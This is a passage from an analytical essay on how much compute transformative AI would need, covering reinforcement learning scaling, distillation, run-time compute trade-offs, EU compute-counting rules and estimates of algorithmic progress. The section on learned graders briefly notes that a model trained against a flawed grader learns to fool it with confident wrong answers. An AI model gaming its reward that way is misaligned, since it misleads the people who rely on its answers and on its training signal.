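If RL only chose among methods the model already had, developers would have to teach it new ones through imitation. The evidence on whether RL is this limited is mixed. On most of the maths tests, RL made the model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. On a puzzle called BoxNet, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries.

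*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this more closely in chess, where a computer can check every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also found correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it strengthened many wrong moves too.

### Ord's millionfold estimate

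The amount of information per token doesn't show how quickly a model improves, so in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Ord also looks at test scores. He uses two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think a hundred times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%, a gain nearly twice as large.

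At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and its successor o3 supports this. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then converts this to generations of GPT models. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that a model would have to think about 1,000 times longer to get the same improvement, and RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time:

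100 × pre-training compute ≈ 1,000 × thinking time ≈ 1,000,000 × RL compute

This estimate is much less certain than the AIME results because it multiplies two rough conversions. If thinking 300 times longer were enough to match a GPT generation, RL compute would have to grow only about 100,000-fold. The RL scores also come from a single competition.

Ord thinks RL has seemed to need little compute mainly because developers used so little for it at first. The table shows how total training compute changes as they increase RL compute tenfold at a time and keep pre-training compute the same.

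| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total, with pre-training as 1 | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |

According to Ord, a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that RL had caught up with pre-training. The chart may have measured chip time rather than FLOP, because the estimated FLOP for Grok-3 and Grok 4 differ by only about a tenth. If RL took between a tenth and a half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a millionfold increase would require between 5 × 10^31 and 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP. The higher figure equals the corrected upper bound for imitating scientists. On Ord's numbers, improving a model by one GPT generation through RL could therefore take as much compute as training it to imitate scientists almost perfectly.

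### How much the cheap start bought

The early gains from RL took little compute or money compared with pre-training, even if further gains take a lot. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by RL without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. This took 100,000 hours of chip time, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that R1's RL stage cost about $1 million, while leading developers often spend tens of millions on pre-training a model.

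The published FLOP figures are less consistent. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1. That seems too high for the RL stage if it took about as long as R1-Zero's. Even at full speed, about 10^15 operations per second per chip, 100,000 chip-hours comes to only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI increased its RL compute quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, it released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage.

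GPT-5 provides some evidence of how much pre-training RL can replace. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI put more RL into a smaller model. GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, though its final training run probably used less compute. Epoch estimates that the new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on improved post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training. This cuts the total about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

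The factor of ten is rough. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training, but OpenAI doesn't say which models share the same pre-training. For example, Epoch pairs o3 with GPT-4o, but o3 may have started from GPT-4.1. For several other developers' models, Epoch didn't have enough data to make the comparison.

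GPT-4.5 might also have been an unusually poor model, which would make the savings look larger. tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. Their scores show how performance grows with pre-training compute when the algorithms hardly change. Judged against that trend, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. More pre-training still improved models, but other ways to improve them now took much less compute.

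A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI made a better product with much less compute, so a change of method can replace a large amount of compute. But market pressure also affected OpenAI's choice of method. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training tasks and experimental compute to apply as much RL to a larger model. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra suggests it was right.

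Epoch and Ord disagree about the value of additional RL. Epoch wrote that tripling the compute for the later stages of training had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. On Ord's figures, a millionfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, so tripling RL compute is equivalent to a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training compute. Both could be right if the first few increases in RL compute helped most. In that case the tenfold saving is real, but developers can't expect to repeat it by adding more RL.

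### RL gains that level off

In controlled experiments, the gains from RL do level off. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured how often it solved maths problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the rate approaches the ceiling.

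B was about 2 for their best method, ScaleRL. At that value, a model makes 90% of its possible gain by the time compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99% by ten times. The AIME scores that Ord used rose much more slowly with compute. They took 10,000 times as much compute to get from 20% to 80%, which implies a B of about 0.3 if scores can range from 0% to 100%. But the two curves may not be comparable, because Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on the same 53,000 problems, while OpenAI may have changed the model and the problems between o1 and o3.

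The ceiling matters for the compute requirement because no amount of RL will get a model past it. However, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one version of the method by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Allowing longer attempts also raised the ceiling, though the model learned more slowly at first. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

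Khatri and colleagues fitted ScaleRL's curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also extended their runs to almost twice the compute they had used to fit their curves. Training on maths alone kept adding about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, while training on maths and code levelled off. They cite Meta's report that its Muse Spark model made steady gains like those from maths alone. Extrapolating by a factor of two is weak evidence of what would happen after another factor of a thousand.

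A model's performance after RL also depends on its pre-training. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed some of them worked examples, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. The models that best predicted human moves before RL solved the most puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models pre-trained on more games improved faster as RL compute grew. Versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens showed the same pattern in maths.

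From these results, Shen and colleagues estimated the best way to divide a compute budget between pre-training and RL. For small budgets, almost all of it should go to pre-training, because RL can do little with a weak model. RL's best share grew from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters, and their fitted formula gives 28% for one with 680 million. At 28%, total compute is about 1.4 times the pre-training compute.

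Chess puzzles are short and a computer can check every answer, so the best share for scientific research could be very different. But the experiments give no reason to expect RL to make imitation unnecessary, because a better imitation stage makes the RL that follows more productive.

### Partial credit and learned graders

Developers could get more information from each attempt by replacing a single pass-or-fail reward with a score, or with a separate reward for each stage of the task. A score from 0 to 10 carries up to 3.5 bits. A research project with 100 stages, each of which a computer could mark as pass or fail, would provide up to 100 bits. Rewarding each stage also shortens what Cotra calls the effective horizon, because the model gets feedback sooner.

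A more detailed score helps only if the details are meaningful. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Rewarding intermediate stages can also teach a model to complete them without achieving the final goal.

Where a computer can't check the answer, a developer can train another model to grade it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts this extra compute as part of the RL budget and treats reward quality as something developers can put more compute into. A grader as large as the model being trained needs about 2 operations per parameter to read each token of an attempt, which adds a quarter to the usual 8. If the grader also writes an analysis as long as the attempt, the total increase is about half.

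A grader's mistakes are a bigger problem than the compute it uses. If a grader makes random mistakes 10% of the time, a reward that would otherwise carry one bit of information carries only 0.53 bits. At a 25% error rate it carries 0.19 bits, so the model needs about five times as many attempts to get the same information. Extra attempts don't help if the mistakes are systematic. A grader that rewards confident but wrong answers will teach the model to give them, and more RL will make the model better at fooling the grader. All the scaling curves above come from tasks with answers a computer could check, so they don't show how often this would happen.

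### Longer tasks

As models take on longer tasks, each reward requires more compute. METR found that o3 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that an attempt at such a task takes about a million tokens, which gives RL less than one bit of information per million tokens. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to human working time, a month-long project would take about 100 million tokens.

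Under the corrected scaling law, the 10^27 FLOP imitation stage from the previous section would train a model with about 3.3 trillion parameters. At 8 operations per parameter, each token in RL takes 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP. The table shows the compute needed for 1.6 million attempts, the number in the Qwen experiment. It leaves out the extra computation that relates distant tokens to each other, which would increase the compute for the longest attempts.

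| Length of each attempt | Tokens | FLOP per attempt | FLOP for 1.6 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard maths problem | 10,000 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^23 |
| An hour and a half of human work | 1 million | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^25 |
| A month of human work | 100 million | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 |

With this number of attempts, RL takes less compute than the imitation stage for tasks of up to about 35 hours, roughly a working week. For month-long projects, it takes four times as much. The two stages together then take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still 50,000 times less than the corrected upper bound for imitation alone.

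RL on month-long projects would also take a long time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a single attempt lasts more than 11 days, so 200 updates in sequence would take over six years. ScaleRL lets the model continue its attempts while the training program updates it, and the attempts can lag by up to eight updates. If that worked as well for month-long projects, it could cut the time to about ten months.

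However, the number of attempts could be far too low. In the Qwen experiment, 1.6 million attempts improved a model's maths, but learning to do research across many fields might take many more. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that progress in maths didn't reliably carry over to other subjects. After training on the same maths problems, Qwen got better and Gemma, a Google model, got worse at some other tasks, while on others Qwen got worse and Gemma got better. Ord suspects that RL generally teaches narrower skills than pre-training. If so, developers would have to pay for separate training in each field.

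Cotra's formula gives a much higher figure. A model with 3.3 trillion parameters would need about 2 × 10^13 learning signals, ten million times as many as Qwen got from RL. If each signal required a month-long project, training would take about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, and RL would raise the requirement well above the imitation bound. But her formula describes how a model learns a task from scratch, and a model that has already learned from human text should need far fewer signals. Experiments with short problems suggest that millions of signals can make a clear difference, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for month-long projects.

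## Distillation, generated data and thinking time: which compute counts

A model's training run no longer accounts for all the compute behind its abilities. Three methods make the run smaller by moving compute elsewhere. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, which took compute to train. A model can learn from its own best attempts, but the developer also used compute to generate the attempts it threw away. A finished model can compute for longer on each problem, which adds compute to every later use.

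A training total that leaves out the larger model's compute can be a thousand times too small. Longer computation on each problem replaces some training, but for current models there is evidence only for about a tenfold reduction in training compute.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher may write answers for the student to imitate. It may also process existing text and supply its probability for every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the text alone. If a sentence could end in "rain" or "snow", the student gets a probability for each word from one example.

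*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) estimates the compute with a formula that, for a fixed set of texts, comes to:

training FLOP = 6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

The teacher only makes predictions, so it uses 2 operations per parameter instead of the 6 used in training. If the teacher is more than three times as large as the student, running it takes more compute than training the student. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

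*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) reports measurements of the electricity used at each stage. Students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters were fine-tuned on outputs from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and identical students were fine-tuned directly on the answers in the original datasets. For the smallest student, direct training took 7.0 kilowatt-hours and distillation took 16.9, including 11 to run the teacher. The distilled student kept 70% of the teacher's performance, averaged over five tests, and the directly trained student kept 69%. With 7 billion parameters, the distilled student kept 78% and the directly trained student kept 90%.

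The smallest student learned in fewer steps, which saved about 17% if only its own training is counted. A developer would have to reuse the teacher's stored probabilities for about ten students of that size, or about four of the largest, to save as much electricity as the teacher used.

The direct training also relied on a teacher model, since two of the three datasets consist largely of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated. The 7.0 kilowatt-hours don't include R1's compute.

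Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, counted the compute used to train the teacher. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss. If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training with the same compute, but ordinary training catches up once compute passes a limit, which is higher for larger students. A better teacher can produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard for the student to reproduce. If the developer has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student, ordinary training is always the better use of compute.

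On this evidence, distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time, but it does reduce the compute needed to copy it. However, the experiments measured loss on web text, and distillation may help more with reasoning. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares two models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter starting model. The one trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of problems on the AIME maths competition, while the one trained with RL instead solved 47%. The higher score also required the compute used to train R1.

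### Learning from selected attempts

A model can also produce its own training data. It attempts many problems, a test or a judge selects the good attempts, and the developer trains the model on those. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes this use of a model during training from its use to serve customers, although the computation is the same.

The selection supplies the new information, and nobody has to write solutions. But as in RL, the model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

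Game programs can improve their own training data by searching ahead. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes networks trained to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A network began with random play and, like AlphaGo Zero, learned from the better moves that the search found. On a board nine cells wide, it reached nearly perfect play in under three hours on one gaming graphics card. It then stopped improving because there were almost no better moves left to find.

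With language models, the gains can stop earlier if the selection is unreliable. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming problems. AlphaCode's success rate kept rising with more attempts when every attempt could be checked, but levelled off when it could submit only ten, chosen by an imperfect filter. A model trained on such a selection would learn from the wrong solutions the filter let through as well as from the correct ones.

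DeepSeek used the method partway through developing R1. The model made several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions for the next round of training. If each attempt was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek kept one in four, generating them all took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the model. More RL followed, so R1's final scores can't be used to measure how much this round added.

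A developer could repeat the cycle, with each improved model generating better training data for the next. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the conditions for this are in place but that one can't tell from public data whether laboratories are doing it. We therefore have little basis for estimating how much repeating the cycle would lower the compute requirement.

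### Computing longer on each problem

Run-time compute is the number of operations a trained model uses to do a task. A developer can increase it by letting the model write more reasoning, search through more possibilities or make several attempts.

Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and run-time compute in the board game Hex. He saved 2,800 versions of his networks during training and tested some of them, letting them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. A network with ten times more training compute played equally well with about 15 times less run-time compute. If that rate holds over two tenfold steps, a network with 100 times less training compute would need about 225 (15 × 15) times more run-time compute to play equally well.

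Villalobos and Atkinson, writing for Epoch AI, estimated the exchange rate for other tasks too. The table compares these estimates with a more recent one from Ruiloba Portilla.

| Source and task | Reduction in training compute | Increase at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks that divide into steps | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
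| Villalobos and Atkinson, code and formal proofs with cheap checking | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | About 10-fold | 14-fold, in tokens |

To estimate RL's returns, Ord uses a thousandfold increase, the top of Epoch's range for a hundredfold saving. His earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, implies an increase of anywhere from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. Using the Hex rate of 225 instead of 1,000 lowers the RL increase that matches one GPT generation from a millionfold to about 50,000-fold.

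The figures for code and proofs are the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson extended their formula over twice the range of the data, and on an easier set of maths problems, more attempts eventually stopped improving results.

Ruiloba Portilla compared current reasoning models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% with 111,000 tokens, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference in tokens as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give 1.16, which is almost exactly the rate in Hex.

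The agreement may be a coincidence. Smaller models use fewer operations per token, so if the models trained with less compute had a third of the parameters, their run-time compute rose only about fivefold. Some of these models may also have learned from larger teacher models, in which case 10^24 FLOP leaves out part of the compute used to make them.

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, which allows a closer comparison. The larger one had nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every run-time setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per additional token. Longer reasoning therefore seems to replace training least well on hard tasks, which matter most for transformative AI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference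 cost burden?* (2026) adds that RL has let models do some tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of run-time compute.

Trading training compute for thinking time could still lower the estimate from imitation. Under the corrected scaling law, a model trained with 10^32.4 FLOP has about 1.9 × 10^15 parameters, so writing a 5,600-token paper takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second uses that much in six hours, so a scientist who spends 500 hours on a paper uses about 80 times as much. If an AI could use that much compute per paper, and the Hex exchange rate applied to science, the training requirement would fall about fortyfold, to 10^30.8 FLOP.

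At the same rate, cutting training compute to 10^27 FLOP would take about two million times more run-time compute. That would be a 250,000-fold cut in training compute, and Villalobos and Atkinson don't expect the trade to work beyond a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Wide use also increases the total compute needed at run time. If each human-equivalent worker needed a thousand times more run-time compute, the world's AI hardware in 2023 could have run only 10,000 workers instead of 10 million. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, developers can reach a given performance with the least total compute by using similar amounts for training and for running the model. At the Hex rate, about 54% goes to training. A developer who plans to run millions of copies would therefore use much more training compute than the minimum.

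### One project, six totals

Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 3.3 trillion parameters, using 10^27 FLOP, and improves it with RL. The model then writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and the laboratory trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train the student

2 × (3.3 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to write the text

For RL, suppose the laboratory trains on 1.6 million attempts of a million tokens each, after keeping only one in ten of the attempts the model generated. Each token kept takes 6 operations per parameter to train on and 20 to generate, because the model generated ten tokens for every one kept. The total is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10^25 if only the updates to the model are counted.

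The laboratory also abandoned an earlier run halfway, and its experiments took three times as much compute as the large model's pre-training.

| Part of the project | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Writing the student's training text | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training the teacher | 10^27 | 1.03 × 10^27 |
| RL on the teacher, including discarded attempts | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
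| Abandoned run | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Experiments | 3 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

The last total is about 5,000 times the first. Counting the teacher's pre-training and the text it writes multiplies the student's total by about 1,150. Adding the RL, the abandoned run and the experiments multiplies that by only another 4.5, which hardly matters when estimates of the requirement differ by factors of thousands. RL would matter more if each attempt were the length of a month-long project or if the laboratory kept only one attempt in a thousand.

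In 2020, the meaning of "training FLOP" was fairly clear. GPT-3 learned from human-written text in one main run, and it answered without reasoning at length first. For the student in the table, the term could mean 9 × 10^23 or 10^27. A forecaster who used the lower figure would conclude that the compute requirement had fallen a thousandfold, and might credit better algorithms, although someone still had to train the teacher.

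The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define training compute in two ways. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and for that test a developer counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. For other models, the developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

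If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count the compute used to train teachers or models that grade attempts, or to run experiments that only inform the researchers. It also excludes the compute used to generate publicly available data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. In the example, the student counts as 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP if the teacher's text is private, which is above the threshold, but only 9 × 10^23 FLOP if the text is public, which is well below it.

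These rules give companies a figure they can calculate, but what a forecaster should count depends on the question. To predict when anyone will first build transformative AI, the total should include the compute used to train the teacher, since no stronger model will already exist to learn from. To predict how soon others could follow, it may be enough to count the compute used to train the student and generate the text it learns from, provided they can get the teacher's outputs.

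### What an estimate should specify

A compute requirement is much easier to compare with others if it states:

- the task, and how much run-time compute and how many attempts the model may use
- the year of the algorithms
- which existing models and generated data the developer may learn from
- whether the total includes teachers, discarded attempts and the models that grade them
- whether it covers one training run or the whole project, with its failures and experiments

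For example, a forecaster might estimate that a developer with 2026 algorithms, and no stronger model to learn from, needs 10^29 FLOP for pre-training and RL. That total would include discarded attempts and grading but not failed runs or experiments. The model would have to do a day of a researcher's work in one attempt with at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about what a brain uses in eight hours at 10^15 operations per second. Cotra's estimates are fairly close to this level of detail, because they specify 2020 algorithms and a model that uses about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Larsen's estimate of 10^29 FLOP specifies neither the year of the algorithms nor a limit on run-time compute, so someone who allows long reasoning and someone who doesn't could both accept it while disagreeing about how capable the model has to be.

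## Turning better algorithms into effective compute

To update an estimate made for 2020 algorithms to 2026, we have to know how much compute better software has saved since 2020. Published estimates of the saving range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measured different things. The saving also depends on the task and the size of the training run, so a multiplier measured on small runs can be off by a factor of a hundred or more for large ones. It may not apply at all to a new training method.

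### Two curves and the gap between them

On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the horizontal axis is a factor of ten, models of several sizes that share the same software form a rising line. Better software moves the line to the left, because the developer needs less compute to reach any given level. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the efficiency gain, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain. If the old software needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some level and the new software needs 10^23, the gain is tenfold, and each physical FLOP with the new software counts as ten effective FLOP.

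Often researchers can see only the vertical gap. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that took about the same amount of training compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To convert the higher score into a compute saving, Epoch has to estimate how much more compute a model like GPT-3 would have needed to match it. It estimates 2 to 5 times more for each year between the models, or about 30 to 3,000 times more over five years.

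The conversion depends heavily on the slope of the old line, which is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute used to add. Suppose the new model scores 30 points higher than the old software would with the same compute. The new software is then equivalent to 1,000 times more compute if the slope was 10 points, but only 100 times more if it was 15.

### Four estimates of the yearly saving

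Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by measuring the horizontal distance directly. They trained later image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. The size of the gain depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It made 90 passes through its training data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold.

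In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. The formula estimates how well a model predicts text, given the model's size, training data and release date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which one of its creators now calls clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter. If the developers with the best software also tend to train the largest models, the formula can't easily separate the effect of better software from the effect of size. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

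Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the slope and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share the same software but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models:

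e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. But the slope is based on only 12 models, and the results differ across the three generations. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly reduction, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The full range is from no reduction to 50-fold.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) sets capability levels and tracks how the smallest training compute known to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The researcher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

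| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Recognising images as well as AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests, mostly pre-training compute | Up to 2025 | About 6-fold |
| MIRI | Matching the test scores of earlier models | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

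A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, drove MIRI's result. If a developer makes up for poor software with a lot of compute, the next competent developer will seem to have made rapid progress. About a week after Grok-3, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same capability level with far less compute, and the field's algorithms can't have improved that much in a week. But removing both models lowered the weighted average only from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

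The method is still fragile, with results for individual capability levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives an even more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

### Catching up is easier than going first

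MIRI's estimate concerns how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. One way is to distil an earlier model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

Newer models may also use more compute when they answer. MIRI's researcher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold saving per year. But although it is smaller, it is more expensive to use because it writes so many more tokens per answer. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used at run time instead.

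The first developer of transformative AI will have no equally capable model to learn from, so the compute saving that matters is the one better algorithms achieve at the frontier. Measuring it directly would require training a very large model with old methods. Nobody spends that much on obsolete methods, so researchers use small runs to extrapolate how performance under those methods improves with compute. The estimated saving then depends on the slope of that curve.

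### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that if software had improved tenfold a year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the efficiency gains came from by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period.

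Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A modern Transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes gives a higher figure, 21.7, because it ignores the overlap between some of them.

The gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened with compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a line to each, taking 1.9 as the loss that no amount of training removes:

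LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

C is training compute in FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer. The results below use these rounded constants.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^17.2 | 15 |
| 10^19 | 10^21.3 | 220 |
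| 10^22 | 10^25.5 | 3,200 |
| 10^25 | 10^29.7 | 47,000 |

Every row describes the same Transformer and the same LSTM. Matching a tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute takes a 24-fold increase in the LSTM's, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute even without new algorithms. If developers use 3.6 times as much compute each year, algorithms will appear to improve by 64% a year when measured against LSTMs.

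Gundlach and colleagues get 63% for a similar comparison. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. This design is roughly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so the series shows no yearly progress when the baseline is ordinary Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues find a second gain that grows with scale, from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Before the Chinchilla paper, a scaling law from OpenAI had led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little text. The mistake hardly mattered in small runs, but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the study uses for 2023, correcting it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. That figure is based on the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones give about 2.4. Using the corrected constants would make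 little difference to the total gain, because the study's method would attribute the rest to the switch from LSTMs.

Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 at that level of compute. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of their total, though they warned that this share might be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in computer hardware over ten years.

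These totals depend on a long extrapolation. All the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than the runs these totals describe. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the lines still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a large source of progress is still missing.

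Other evidence suggests that the largest gains need scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Josephson (2025) reports that three improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain in a model with 165 million parameters. From earlier research, he estimates that the Transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. One of his three improvements, FlashAttention, saves time rather than operations, so the saving in FLOP may be less than 3.5-fold.

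### Better data helps some tasks more than others

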